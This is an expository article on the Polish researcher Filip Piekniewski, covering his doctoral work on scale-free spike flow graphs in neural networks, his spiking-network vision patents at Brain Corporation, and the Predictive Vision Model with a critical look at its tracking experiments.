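# Filip Piekniewski: from mathematical research in Poland to robot vision and public scepticism about deep learning

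## Education and doctoral research in Poland

Filip Piekniewski (Piękniewski in Polish) is a Polish researcher in computer vision and artificial intelligence who lives in San Diego. He trained in the mathematics of neural networks, moved into robot vision, and became widely known in May 2018 for "AI winter is well on its way", a blog post in which he forecast a slump in AI.

Piekniewski's first papers on neural networks date from 2004, when he was at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, his home town. He defended his doctorate in April 2009 and taught in Toruń the following winter. Around 2010 he moved to San Diego to work on robot vision at Brain Corporation, where he and his colleagues were filing patent applications by 2011. In 2016 they published the Predictive Vision Model, a network that learns from video by predicting the next frame. He published his post on the AI winter in 2018.

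### Neural networks and AI winters

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Learning means adjusting the weights. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of these units on large amounts of data. In supervised learning, people have labelled the data with the right answers, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the labels. Unsupervised learning uses unlabelled data, so the training signal has to come from the data itself, for instance from how well the network predicts what follows.

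The output of an ordinary unit is a number, which roughly stands for how often a nerve cell fires. The units of a spiking neural network communicate by brief timed pulses, as nerve cells do, so the moment of each pulse can matter. Ponulak and Kasiński, in *Introduction to spiking neural networks*, survey uses of such units from neurobiology to engineering. Piekniewski's simulations relied on a spiking unit that the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich had published in 2003. It has a voltage *v* and a slower recovery variable *u*, and *I* is its input:

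dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When *v* reaches 30 millivolts, the unit has fired; *v* then drops to *c*, and *u* rises by *d*. Different values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* reproduce the steady firing, bursts and oscillations of different nerve cells. Piekniewski wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Spontaneous Scale-free Structures in Spike Flow Graphs for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2008), that models built on firing rates take little computation but largely ignore timing, and so may lose something important.

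Ten years before he forecast an AI winter, Piekniewski recounted in his thesis an earlier long stall in neural network research. An AI winter is a period in which interest in AI and funding for it fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. Around 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a single unit that could learn to sort inputs into two classes. It could only separate classes that lie on either side of a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), so it could not report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Several layers of units can do that, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the whole approach in 1969. The revival came in the 1980s with back-propagation, an algorithm that uses the error at the output to work out how to change the weights in every layer.

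### Toruń, Schreiber and the Warsaw degree

Piekniewski's two papers of 2004 were about ways to visualise what layered perceptrons do. By his own account, he had begun working with Tomasz Schreiber, a mathematician at the same faculty, in 2003. His next papers drew heavily on statistical physics.

His master's thesis, in Polish, analyses the stability and phase diagrams of "locally Hopfield" networks with highly correlated periodic patterns. In the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, every unit connects to every other, and each overall state has an energy. Updates tend to lower the energy until the network settles in a minimum. If the weights place the minima at stored patterns, the updates restore damaged patterns, and the network works as a memory. In a locally Hopfield network only nearby units connect, which makes it resemble the Ising model, the physicists' standard model of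 a magnet. A phase diagram shows which kinds of stable state occur at different settings, such as the temperature (here, the amount of randomness in the updates). Piekniewski presented work on these diagrams at conferences in Montreal in 2005 and Vancouver in 2006. His doctoral research also involves energy, temperature and the search for lowest-energy states.

Schreiber supervised the doctorate, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Tomasz Franciszek Schreiber* entry lists Piekniewski as his only student. Schreiber died on 1 December 2010, aged 35. In *Science, dogma and mysteries*, Piekniewski recalled Schreiber's interest in fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. He also recalled thinking that science was more or less complete when he finished his master's degree, and being much less sure of that by the time of his PhD. He wrote this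 nearly thirteen years later, in an essay attacking scientific dogma, so it is better evidence of how he came to see his training than of what he thought at the time.

The University of Warsaw awarded Piekniewski's doctorate, although he and his supervisor both belonged to the university in Toruń. Warsaw's *Doctorates* list confirms the defence date on his home page, 1 April 2009, and dates the award to 23 April. It gives his degree as "Doctor of mathematical sciences in computer sciences", while others on the list hold the same title "in mathematics". His was therefore a computer science doctorate within the mathematical sciences, which fits a thesis that combines theorems with simulations.

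### How a simulation yields a spike flow graph

The thesis is about the structure of networks. A node's degree is the number of links it has. If every possible link in a large network is equally likely, nearly all nodes have a degree close to the average. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. The degrees follow a power law, meaning that the number of nodes with degree *k* is proportional to *k*^−γ. If γ is 2, doubling the degree cuts the number of nodes with that degree to a quarter.

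Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert had shown in 1999 that such networks can arise when new nodes keep arriving and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Their model gives an exponent of 3. Piekniewski did not think it described brains, which do not grow this way. The biological evidence was also mixed. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the number of highly connected cells falls off exponentially, faster than any power law. But in a brain-scanning study, Eguíluz and colleagues (2005) found a power law with an exponent of about 2 in the network of human brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. This left open whether activity alone could produce a power law in a network whose wiring is complete from the start.

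Piekniewski and Schreiber introduced a deliberately simple model in *Emergence of Scale-free Spike Flow Graphs in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007). They published the full argument in the journal *Neural Networks* as *Spontaneous scale-free structure of spike flow graphs in recurrent neural networks* (2008), and it forms the core of the thesis.

The model has *N* neurons. Neuron *i* holds a whole number σᵢ of charges, and a fixed weight wᵢⱼ links each pair of neurons. The program draws the weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Every arrangement of the charges has an energy,

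H = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ |σᵢ − σⱼ|, summed over all i ≠ j.

A difference in charge between two neurons raises the energy if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. At each step, the program picks two neurons at random and calculates how moving one unit of charge from the first to the second would change the energy. If the energy would fall or stay the same, the program makes the transfer, which represents a spike. If the energy would rise by ΔH, the program makes the transfer only with probability exp(−βΔH), where β is large when the temperature is low.

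The spike flow graph records these transfers. Its nodes are the neurons, and the edge from *i* to *j* carries the number of charges that went from *i* to *j* during the run. A neuron's in-degree is the total on its incoming edges. Every neuron is connected to every other, so any structure in the graph has to come from the transfers.

Take three neurons, A, B and C, with one charge each, and weights of −1 between A and B, −1 between A and C, and +1 between B and C. All charges are equal, so the energy is 0. Suppose the program first draws a move from B to A. The charges become 2, 0 and 1 and the energy falls to −2, so the move goes ahead and the edge from B to A gets a 1. A move from C to A then takes the energy to −6, and the edge from C to A gets a 1. Undoing that last move would raise the energy by 4, which at β = 10 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. The run is over in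 practice: A holds everything and has in-degree 2. (In so small a network luck matters. Had the first move gone from A to B, the charges could have stuck at an energy of −2.)

### Why the exponent is 2

Neuron A won because it had the highest support, Sᵢ, which Piekniewski and Schreiber define as minus the sum of a neuron's weights. Once a small elite of neurons holds nearly all the charge, the energy is close to −Σ σᵢSᵢ over that elite, which is lowest when all the charge is on the neuron with the highest support. Typical supports are of the order of √N, about 55 for 3,000 neurons, but the extremes are much larger. In one run of that size, the two highest supports were 220 and 193.

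This suggests a much simpler process, which Piekniewski and Schreiber call winner-take-all dynamics. The elite neurons are ranked by support. A charge starts at one of them, chosen at random, and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neuron of higher rank until it reaches the top. It passes through the neuron of rank *i* with probability exactly 1/*i*, because when it first lands in the top *i* it is equally likely to land on each of those *i* neurons, and if it lands above rank *i* it never comes back down.

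With five neurons and 60 charges, the expected traffic comes out in whole numbers:

| Neuron (rank) | Dropped here | From E | From D | From C | From B | Total arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 12 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| B (2) | 12 | 3 | 5 | 10 | – | 30 |
| C (3) | 12 | 3 | 5 | – | – | 20 |
| D (4) | 12 | 3 | – | – | – | 15 |
| E (5) | 12 | – | – | – | – | 12 |

Each neuron's total is 60 divided by its rank. One neuron has at least 60 arrivals, two have at least 30 and four have at least 15, so halving the threshold doubles the count. For *n* charges and a long ranking, about *n*/*k* neurons have an in-degree above *k*, so the number with an in-degree of about *k* falls as *n*/*k*², a power law with exponent 2.

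The 1/*i* step is solid, but replacing the full network with the ranking is less well justified. Piekniewski states the result as a theorem, yet he supports this replacement by comparing orders of magnitude for large *N*, without bounding the error. Simulations of the full model provide part of the evidence. With 3,000 and 4,000 neurons, β = 10 and about 10*N*² steps per run (90 million for the smaller network), Piekniewski measured exponents within 0.03 of 2. In rare runs two top neurons shared the charge, which can happen when the weight between them is comparable to the gap in their supports.

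The result also requires symmetric, independent weights, a low temperature, a long run and, most importantly, neurons that can store almost unlimited charge. If each neuron can hold only a little, the best ones fill up and stop accepting charge, so the ranking no longer determines how charge flows. For capacities that follow a power law, Piekniewski and Schreiber expected a steeper exponent among the very best neurons and an exponent of 2 further down the ranking, but their simulated networks were too small to test this.

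### From stored charge to simulated nerve cells

Real nerve cells do not accumulate charge; after firing, they return to rest and keep almost no trace of the input they received. Piekniewski therefore proposed that a "neuron" in the model should stand for a group of cells, which can keep one another active and so retain a trace of past input for a while.

He tested this with Izhikevich's spiking units. Networks of single units gave no power law under any settings he tried, because they synchronised either too well or hardly at all. He then built about 3,000 groups of 10 to 20 units, connected one "leader" from each group at random to other leaders, and ran the network for up to 12,000 steps of roughly a millisecond each. To compare two leaders, he slightly blurred their spike trains, multiplied them together and summed the result, which was large when both fired at about the same times. The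 graph of these similarities followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, and about 30 repetitions for each set of parameters gave similar results.

That gives some support to the idea that groups matter, but the graph measures simultaneous firing, while the theorem concerns charge moving from one place to another. Simultaneous firing is closer to what brain scans record, and the exponent agrees with the scanning study, but quite different mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Piekniewski had also built the groups into the model by hand, and he called it a proof of concept.

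The hardest test was a simulation in which groups form on their own. Piekniewski followed a 2004 model by Izhikevich and colleagues, placing 100,000 spiking neurons on a sphere with 8.5 million connections, some of which strengthened or weakened with spike timing. Between 4,000 and 13,000 groups appeared, depending on the search settings, compared with about 1,500 in the original work. But the groups overlapped and kept changing, so it was unclear what counted as traffic between them, and Piekniewski reported that he could not confirm a power law. He presented the attempt as a direction for further research. In a footnote on still larger brain simulations, he added that hardly anybody expected them to lead to strong AI soon, though they might yield a lot of medical knowledge. Izhikevich, then at the Neuroscience Institute in San Diego, had answered his many questions about the code by email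 and later became his co-inventor on the Brain Corporation patents.

### Later papers and teaching

Two networks can share an exponent and still look quite different, so the next problem was how to compare them. *Spectra of the Spike Flow Graphs of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Piekniewski, 2009) used the graph's spectrum, the eigenvalues of the matrix that records its links, which holds much more information about the graph's structure than the degrees do. A 2010 preprint by Piersa, Piekniewski and Schreiber, *Theoretical model for mesoscopic-level scale-free self-organization of functional brain networks*, brought the model closer to what brain scans measure. It gave the network a geometry and let each unit stand for a large number of neurons, roughly what one voxel (the smallest volume a brain scan resolves) contains. A moving charge now represented a wave of activity. In the same year,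 Piekniewski proposed persistent moving spots of activity as a possible physical counterpart of the charge in spiking networks.

In the winter semester of 2009/2010 Piekniewski taught a course of fifteen lectures, Mathematical Foundations of Neuroscience. It began with the electrical behaviour of nerve cells and moved on to dynamical systems, the mathematics of how a state changes over time. Students learned how a small change of input can tip a cell from rest into regular firing, how cells burst and synchronise, and finally how to build large models step by step. One student project was a neuron model by Jarosław Piersa, Piekniewski's co-author on the 2010 preprint. Piersa (2012) continued the research in his Warsaw doctoral thesis, *Scale-freeness and small-world phenomenon in information-flow graphs of geometrical neural networks*, which Piekniewski co-supervised. In June 2013 Piekniewski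 returned to Toruń to give six lectures on spiking networks as a way of organising parallel computation.

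## Spiking networks for robot vision at Brain Corporation

Eugene Izhikevich, whose spiking units Piekniewski had used in Toruń, founded Brain Corporation in San Diego in 2009 with Allen Gruber, a neurologist and entrepreneur. The chip maker Qualcomm was an early investor, and SoftBank's Vision Fund led a much larger funding round in 2017. The company's main product became BrainOS, software that lets floor scrubbers and other commercial machines drive themselves around shops, airports and warehouses.

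Brain Corporation originally had a broader goal, which Piekniewski described as "building brains for robots" in the greeting that opened his blog in 2016. He wrote there that he had worked at the company for more than six years. He probably started in the first months of 2010, since his lectures in Toruń ran into the winter of 2009/2010 and his home page has photographs from San Diego in 2010 and from a vision science meeting in Florida that May. He had left by February 2017, when he listed the company as his previous employer in the slides for a talk, *Predictive Vision Model* (2017).

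Izhikevich brought to the company his neuron model and years of research on how spiking networks learn. In Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013), he asked readers to imagine 100 neurons firing one spike each. The order of firing alone has about 10¹⁵⁸ possibilities, all with the same spike count. The learning rule he favoured, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, also depends on timing. A connection grows stronger when a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker when it arrives shortly after.

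Brain Corporation's patents contain the fullest technical account of Piekniewski's early work there. A US patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, but the inventors need not have built it or measured how well it works.

### From image to spikes

The vision patents begin with an encoder, which turns each video frame into a group of pulses spread over several channels. The latency of a pulse is its delay after a reference moment, such as the start of the frame. In *Spiking Neuron Network Sensory Processing Apparatus And Methods*, Piekniewski's colleague Micah Richert (2014) described encoding image brightness as latency.

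One difficulty is that an object's brightness changes with the lighting. Izhikevich, Petre and Szatmary (2015), in *Invariant pulse latency coding systems and methods*, calculated the latencies of pulses relative to one another, using a function that could be logarithmic. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying every signal by the same factor shifts every pulse by the same amount of time. Suppose the latency in milliseconds is 20 − 4 log₂(*s*), where *s* is the signal strength. Two points with strengths 2 and 8 produce pulses at 16 and 8 milliseconds. If the light doubles, the strengths become 4 and 16 and the pulses come at 12 and 4 milliseconds. The gap is still 8 milliseconds, so a detector that responds to the gap is unaffected.

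Piekniewski was the sole inventor on a patent dealing with faint inputs, *Apparatus and methods for processing inputs in an artificial neuron network* (Piekniewski, 2016). He proposed scaling the inputs with a concave function, one that flattens as its input grows. A square root, for example, leaves an input of 1 unchanged but reduces an input of 100 to 10, so the weaker input has relatively more influence on when the neuron fires.

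### Treating successive views as one object

A cup looks different from every side, and a robot has to learn that all these views show the same cup. Piekniewski, Petre and colleagues (2015) used the timing of views to link them in *Apparatus and methods for temporally proximate object recognition*, a patent they had applied for in June 2011. The object in view rarely changes from one video frame to the next, so views that follow one another closely probably show the same thing. Peter Földiák had built a learning rule on this idea in 1991, but he and most later researchers worked with firing rates, whereas the Brain Corporation group wanted to use spike timing.

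Their main example is a rotating cup. The first frame shows it upright and the next four show it at other angles. The encoder gives even similar angles very different patterns of pulses, and the detector at first responds only to the pattern for the upright cup. When the detector fires, however, it becomes more excitable for a short time, so a poorer match is enough to make it fire again. In simplified form,

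dv/dt = F(v) + e + I

de/dt = −e/τ

where *v* is the detector's state, *F* describes how that state changes without input, *I* is the input from the pulses and *e* is the extra excitability. Each time the detector fires, *e* jumps to a set value and then decays at a rate that depends on τ.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the detector is a simple threshold that fires when *e* and the input add up to at least 10. The upright cup adds 12 and a tilted cup only 7, so the tilted cup alone doesn't trigger it. But if the upright cup comes first, *e* jumps to 5 and then decays, with τ at 200 milliseconds. At the next frame, 42 milliseconds later, *e* is still about 4, so the tilted cup brings the total to 11 and the detector fires. That resets *e* to 5, which helps the detector respond to the next angle. After a gap of half a second, *e* would have fallen to 0.4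 and the tilted cup would not have triggered the detector. For scenes with people, Piekniewski and colleagues suggested a window of 100 to 300 milliseconds, or about two to seven frames.

This extra excitability soon disappears, so the lasting change must come from plasticity. Each time the detector fires at the tilted cup, the channels that have just delivered pulses grow stronger. After hundreds or even tens of thousands of frames, the detector begins to respond to the tilted cup without the upright one appearing first. The earliest pulses in a group also become enough to trigger it, which makes recognition faster.

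With several objects, one detector could end up responding to everything. To prevent this, Piekniewski and colleagues proposed that detectors compete, with the first to fire inhibiting its neighbours. If some frames without either object separate a cup from a ball, the cup detector's extra excitability fades and another detector may respond to the ball. They acknowledged that the system treats two objects as one if they frequently and abruptly replace each other, but considered this rare in real scenes. It is rare when a camera watches a cup turning, but a robot that swings its camera from one object to another could produce such changes.

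The patent supports all this with equations and drawings of how the detectors should respond. It reports no recognition rates, no test videos and no comparison with Földiák's rule or any other method. Its long list of possible uses, from prosthetic devices and surveillance to robot vacuum cleaners, shows what the company wanted to protect but gives no evidence that the method worked in any of them.

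Piekniewski kept working on the idea in a different form. *Apparatus and methods for temporal proximity detection* (Richert and Piekniewski, 2016) uses a matrix to record which units tend to be active in successive frames, then partitions the matrix. The matrix resembles the spike flow graph of Piekniewski's thesis, which also recorded a relation between every pair of units. It stores the association of views in an explicit table rather than in the momentary state of a spiking detector.

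### A common format for spiking networks

A robot needs its network to run in real time. In September 2011 Brain Corporation's researchers filed six related patent applications on this problem, all listing Piekniewski as an inventor. The applications cover neuromorphic systems, which are hardware or software modelled on nerve cells and their connections. Neuroscientists already had convenient simulators, such as NEURON and NEST, but these were awkward to convert into fast engines for robots. Code written in the low-level languages of ordinary chips ran fast, but those languages were poorly suited to huge numbers of small parallel updates.

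*Elementary network description for efficient link between neuronal models and neuromorphic systems* presents Brain Corporation's solution, an intermediate format called the "elementary network description", as a bridge between developers of brain models and manufacturers of neuromorphic hardware. The format reduces the number of translation programs needed. Connecting three simulators directly to three types of chip takes nine programs, whereas a shared format needs only six, one for each simulator and one for each type of chip.

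*Systems and methods for providing a neural network* (Izhikevich, Szatmary and colleagues, 2014) describes the format in detail. A "unit" is a neuron or part of one, with its own memory. A "doublet" is a synapse, the connection through which one neuron affects another; its rules can change its own memory and that of the receiving neuron. A "triplet" joins two units that influence each other continuously, such as neighbouring parts of the same cell. Izhikevich's spiking neuron can be written in only a few lines in this format.

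Some rules run at every clock step, typically once a millisecond, and others run only when a neuron fires, which can greatly reduce the number of updates. The example network in the patent has 1,000 neurons, 800 of them excitatory, meaning their spikes push other neurons towards firing. Each has 100 outgoing synapses, so there are 80,000 excitatory synapses, and updating them all every millisecond would take 80 million updates a second. If each neuron fires five times a second, delivering the spikes takes only 400,000 updates a second, plus at most a similar number when the receiving neurons fire.

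Many synapses may try to change the same neuron at once, so the format requires results that do not depend on the order in which the synapse rules run. Addition meets this requirement because the synapses' contributions to the neuron's input sum to the same total in any order. Different processors can then handle different synapses in parallel.

### One synapse update with numbers

Each excitatory synapse in the example network stores a weight *w*, which starts at 6, and a pending change *sd*, which starts at 0. When a spike arrives, the program adds *w* to the receiving neuron's input and subtracts a penalty from *sd*. The penalty is 1.2 just after that neuron fires and then decays exponentially, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the neuron fires after the spike arrives, the program adds a reward to *sd*. Izhikevich and colleagues left the reward's values blank, so this example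 assumes that it starts at 1.0 and decays at the same rate.

| Time | Event | Calculation | *sd* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Receiving neuron fires | Program stores the time | 0 | 6 |
| 110 ms | Spike arrives at the synapse | Input rises by 6; *sd* falls by 1.2 × e^(−10/20) = 0.728 | −0.728 | 6 |
| 115 ms | Receiving neuron fires again | *sd* rises by 1.0 × e^(−5/20) = 0.779 | 0.051 | 6 |
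| 1,000 ms | Scheduled weight update | *w* rises by 0.01 + *sd*; then *sd* shrinks by a tenth | 0.046 | 6.061 |

The spike came 10 milliseconds after one firing and 5 milliseconds before another, so the reward slightly outweighed the penalty. Without the second firing, the weight would have fallen to 5.282. The program keeps every weight between 0 and 10.

A later version of the format in the same patent drops even the once-a-second update, which is unnecessary work for a synapse that has received no spikes. Instead, when a spike arrives, the program calculates in one step how much *w* and *sd* should have changed since the previous spike. It multiplies *sd* by 0.9999 for each millisecond that has passed, or about 0.905 over a second, close to the original factor of 0.9.

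The patent gives a detailed design, with code for a complete small network, and the savings follow from the arithmetic. But it contains no running times or measurements from a neuromorphic chip, so it does not show how much faster a robot's vision would have run. Qualcomm Technologies came to own part of the patent family, including *Elementary network description for neuromorphic systems with plurality of doublets* (Izhikevich, Szatmary and colleagues, 2015) and *Methods for memory management in parallel networks* (Izhikevich, Canoy and colleagues, 2016). The chip maker evidently thought the design was worth owning, but its ownership does not show how well the design performed.

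### Piekniewski's verdict on detailed simulation

In his February 2017 talk, Piekniewski summed up biologically detailed simulations of the visual system, the field in which he had started, as "Parameter hell, most of the time simply don't work". He described machine learning, by contrast, as only vaguely related to biology but typically successful. He did not name Brain Corporation's models, but he was speaking from experience, since his home page lists spiking models of the visual system among his research activities.

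The patents illustrate what he meant. The equations for a single detector have seven coefficients, not counting the settings for the reset, the extra excitability, the plasticity or the inhibition. Trying ten values of each coefficient would mean testing ten million combinations. A search can also find nothing, as his own had with the single spiking units in his thesis.

He objected to biological detail but had not given up on spikes altogether. In the same talk he included a spiking network among several possible building blocks for the Predictive Vision Model, which he had developed at Brain Corporation and which did not depend on spikes. He also planned to experiment with neuromorphic versions of the model.

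Brain Corporation's later business fits his verdict but is only weak evidence for it. By 2024 the company's latest patents were about motion planning, mapping, blind spots and filtering bright light out of sensor images, which are practical problems for a robot crossing a shop floor without hitting anything. None of the titles mentions spiking neurons. But a cleaning robot can succeed commercially without recognising a cup from every angle, so the company would have had good reason to put navigation first even if its spiking vision models had worked well.

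## The Predictive Vision Model

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Roboticists knew this as Moravec's paradox. In his February 2017 talk, Piekniewski called it "the central problem for AI that has long been neglected".

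His answer was the Predictive Vision Model (PVM). *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent et al., 2016) presented it as an alternative to learning from labelled photographs. In ImageNet, the standard collection of such photographs, the "airplane" category includes a cockpit, the view from a cabin window, wreckage and passengers' snacks. People recognise these because they know what airplanes are for. A network has only the pixels and the label, and if it is large enough it can memorise textures instead. The opposite difficulty is that a single object can change in appearance. As a green basketball rolls across a sunlit room, its colour drifts from blue-green to yellow-green, shadows change its apparent shape and motion blurs it. Piekniewski and colleagues argued that nobody could label enough images to cover all such changes.

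Piekniewski thought a network should learn the causes of the changes it sees. *Learning physics is the way to go* (Piekniewski, 2016) gives the example of an object lit from the left. A system that has learned how light and shadow behave can apply this to an object it has never met, whereas a purely statistical system needs examples lit from every side. He conceded in a footnote that a network has to learn physics through statistics too; the gain comes from reusing what it has learned. In video, the next frame provides the training signal. Much of the world is unpredictable in detail, but what is unpredictable at one scale is often predictable at another. The path of a falling leaf is hard to predict, for example, but the leaf will end up on the ground. He therefore wanted the network to predict at several scales at once.

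This is a good reason to train on video, but accurate prediction does not prove that a network has learned any physics. Successive frames are so alike that copying the current one is a decent forecast. Piekniewski's colleagues had this problem with a related model, described in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (Richert, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). Unless they heavily penalised connections that let a cell predict itself, the network learned little more than to copy its input and classified objects poorly.

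### The Cortical Processor contract

DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work through a "seedling" contract in the Cortical Processor programme, which Dan Hammerstrom had started. DARPA wanted a processor based on hierarchical temporal memory, a family of models of the neocortex, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks human brain-like computers for complex signal processing and data analysis*. Piekniewski and colleagues took many ideas from that family, but they thought neuroscience offered too few firm constraints to build such a system up from single neurons, so they used ordinary, well-understood network components.

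Piekniewski was the principal investigator and wrote the implementation. Patryk Laurent and Csaba Petre worked with him on PVM and the robot experiments, Micah Richert and Dimitry Fisher developed the sister model, and Todd Hylton provided management support. Piekniewski announced the paper and the code in *PVM is out* on 26 July 2016. In *AI the no bullshit approach* (2020), he wrote that the model summarised everything he had learned about vision by then.

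### Inside one unit

PVM consists of many small networks, called units, which all do the same job. A unit on the lowest level watches one patch of the image, 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, and so receives a signal *P* of 108 numbers between 0 and 1. From this it calculates three further sets of 108 numbers:

I(t) = τI(t−1) + (1−τ)P(t)

D(t) = ½ + ½(P(t) − P(t−1))

E(t) = ½ + ½(P\*(t) − P(t))

The integral *I* is a running average that keeps a fading trace of earlier frames, and a larger τ makes the trace last longer. The derivative *D* shows whether each value is rising or falling. *E* is the error of the unit's previous prediction, *P*\*. The halves keep *D* and *E* between 0 and 1, so ½ means no change for *D* and no error for *E*. The last input is the context *C*, which comes from the previous states of the unit itself and other units.

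All these numbers feed a hidden layer *H* of only 49 neurons, and the unit predicts its next signal from those 49 values alone:

H(t) = σ(W_h · [P(t), D(t), I(t), E(t), C(t−1)])

P\*(t+1) = σ(W_p · H(t))

The matrices W_h and W_p contain the weights, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the hidden layer is narrow, the unit must discard detail that does not help it predict. When the next frame arrives, the training rule adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, Σ(P\*(t+1) − P(t+1))².

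This example follows one full step of a unit with two pixels, one hidden neuron and invented weights. Light spreads across the patch from the left, τ is 0.5, and the previous integrals equal the previous signals.

| Quantity | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Previous signal, P(t−1) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Current signal, P(t) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Integral, I(t) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Derivative, D(t) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
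| Earlier prediction, P\*(t) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Previous error, E(t) | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| New prediction, P\*(t+1) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Next signal, P(t+1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Squared error | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The neighbour on the left, which the light has already reached, sends a context value of 0.9. If the signals, derivatives and context have weights of 1 and the integrals and errors have weights of −1, the total is 3.3 − 1.95 = 1.35, and σ turns it into a hidden value of 0.794. Output weights of 2 and 0.5 then give the two predictions. Both are too low, so training raises the weights. For the right pixel's output weight, the slope of the squared error is −0.039. With a learning rate of 1, the weight would go from 0.5 to 0.539, and this change alone would raise the prediction from 0.598 to 0.605. The real learning rate started at 0.0002 and later fell to 0.00001, which is one reason training took tens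 of millions of steps.

### From units to a hierarchy

The network in the paper had 350 units on six levels. The lowest level was a grid of 16 by 16 units, which covered a picture of 96 by 96 pixels. Above it were grids of 8 by 8, 4 by 4, 3 by 3 and 2 by 2, and a single unit at the top. Each unit above the lowest level received 196 hidden values from four units below it and learned to predict them. It therefore predicted a compressed description of a larger part of the scene. The network reduced the picture's 27,648 numbers to 12,544 on the lowest level and 49 at the top.

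Units also send their hidden values to neighbouring units and to the units below, and the top unit sends its values to every other unit. These links supply the context. If a ball rolls behind a chair, the units that process that part of the image no longer receive input from the ball, but neighbouring and higher units may still hold traces of its movement, which help predict where it will reappear.

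Each unit learns only from its own prediction error. In a conventional deep network, back-propagation can weaken the error at every layer, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so six such layers can shrink the signal to 1/4,096, before counting the effect of the weights. In PVM the error crosses only the two layers of weights inside a unit, however tall the hierarchy is. Piekniewski added in *Predictive Vision in a nutshell* that a larger picture needs more units, but these learn in parallel, so training should take no longer if computing power grows in proportion.

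He also wrote there that feedback "cannot mess things up", because a unit gives weight to context only if it improves the prediction. In the sister model, however, Richert and colleagues needed a slow learning rate to keep the feedback from oscillating.

Local learning also has a drawback. A unit keeps whatever helps to predict its own patch, and no higher layer corrects it if it discards a detail that a later task needs. The vanishing gradient was also a smaller obstacle by 2016 than the argument implies, because networks with shortcut connections between layers already trained well at great depth. Piekniewski and colleagues objected that the shortcuts made these networks effectively shallow.

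In *Scaling up AI*, Piekniewski (2016) considered a model scalable only if a bigger copy on more hardware gave better results in about the same time, as a weather simulation does on a finer grid. No published work tested PVM this way. According to Piekniewski's notes on the released code, the team included a much bigger network in the download but used it for none of the published results. Increasing the sister model from 200 to 400 cells per layer improved classification substantially, but a further increase to 900 added little.

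### Following a ball, a sign and a face

To measure what PVM had learned, the team tested it on object tracking, in which a program must draw a box around a target in every frame or report that the target is absent. They filmed a green basketball, stop signs and one author's face with an ordinary camera, and left in the shadows, glare and blur.

| Target | Training video | Test video |
|---|---|---|
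| Green ball | 12,764 frames (8.5 min) | 34,791 frames (23 min) |
| Stop sign | 15,342 frames (10 min) | 22,240 frames (15 min) |
| Face | 29,444 frames (19.6 min) | 34,199 frames (23 min) |

For this task, each unit received an extra output, trained on hand-drawn boxes to be high wherever the target was. Averaging these outputs over all levels gave a heat map, and a simple routine drew a box around its peak.

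The first of the three measures, success, is based on overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 pixels and cover 150, so their overlap is one third. The success curve shows the fraction of frames whose overlap exceeds each level, and the score is the area under the curve. Precision is the fraction of frames in which the centres of the two boxes are within 20 pixels of each other, a generous margin in a picture only 96 pixels wide. The team added a third measure, accuracy, which counts the frames in which the tracker's centre falls inside the true box and those in which it correctly reports that the target is absent.

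The main competitors were STRUCK, TLD and CMT, three of the best general trackers of the time. There were also two simple colour trackers and two controls, one that never moved its box and one that always chose the centre of the picture. After 39 million training steps, PVM scored higher than the established trackers on all three targets and all three measures, by a wide margin for the ball and the sign. After 95 million steps, its score was close to that of the true boxes when they were randomly shifted and resized by up to 40%. It also correctly reported no target in almost two thirds of the frames without one, whereas STRUCK always reported a target.

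But the comparison favoured PVM. Most trackers of this kind learn their target from a single frame, while PVM had thousands of labelled frames of the object it had to follow. For the ball, 95 million steps over 12,764 frames meant more than 7,000 passes through the same video. All the trackers also had to work at PVM's low resolution, which may have hurt those that depend on fine detail. Piekniewski and colleagues cited two trackers built on deep networks but did not run them, so the experiment could not show that PVM was better than deep learning.

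The sister model provides a useful check because its developers also tested it on a public benchmark. It did slightly worse than STRUCK on that benchmark but far better on the team's own basketball videos. Richert and colleagues pointed out that STRUCK's makers had tuned it for the public benchmark, and that their own model might be tuned to the basketball videos, which they had used during development. An advantage that appears only on a team's own data is weak evidence of better tracking in general.

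A second experiment tested more directly how much the network learns without labels. The team trained PVM for 50 million steps on unlabelled video of all three targets and of Brain Corporation's offices, then froze everything except the tracking outputs and trained those for at most a million steps. Tracking was slightly worse than in the first experiment but in many cases still better than with the other trackers. Since the predictive part could no longer change, its unlabelled training must have produced features useful for tracking. But that training had included the ball, the signs and the face, so the experiment did not show whether the features would work for an unfamiliar object.

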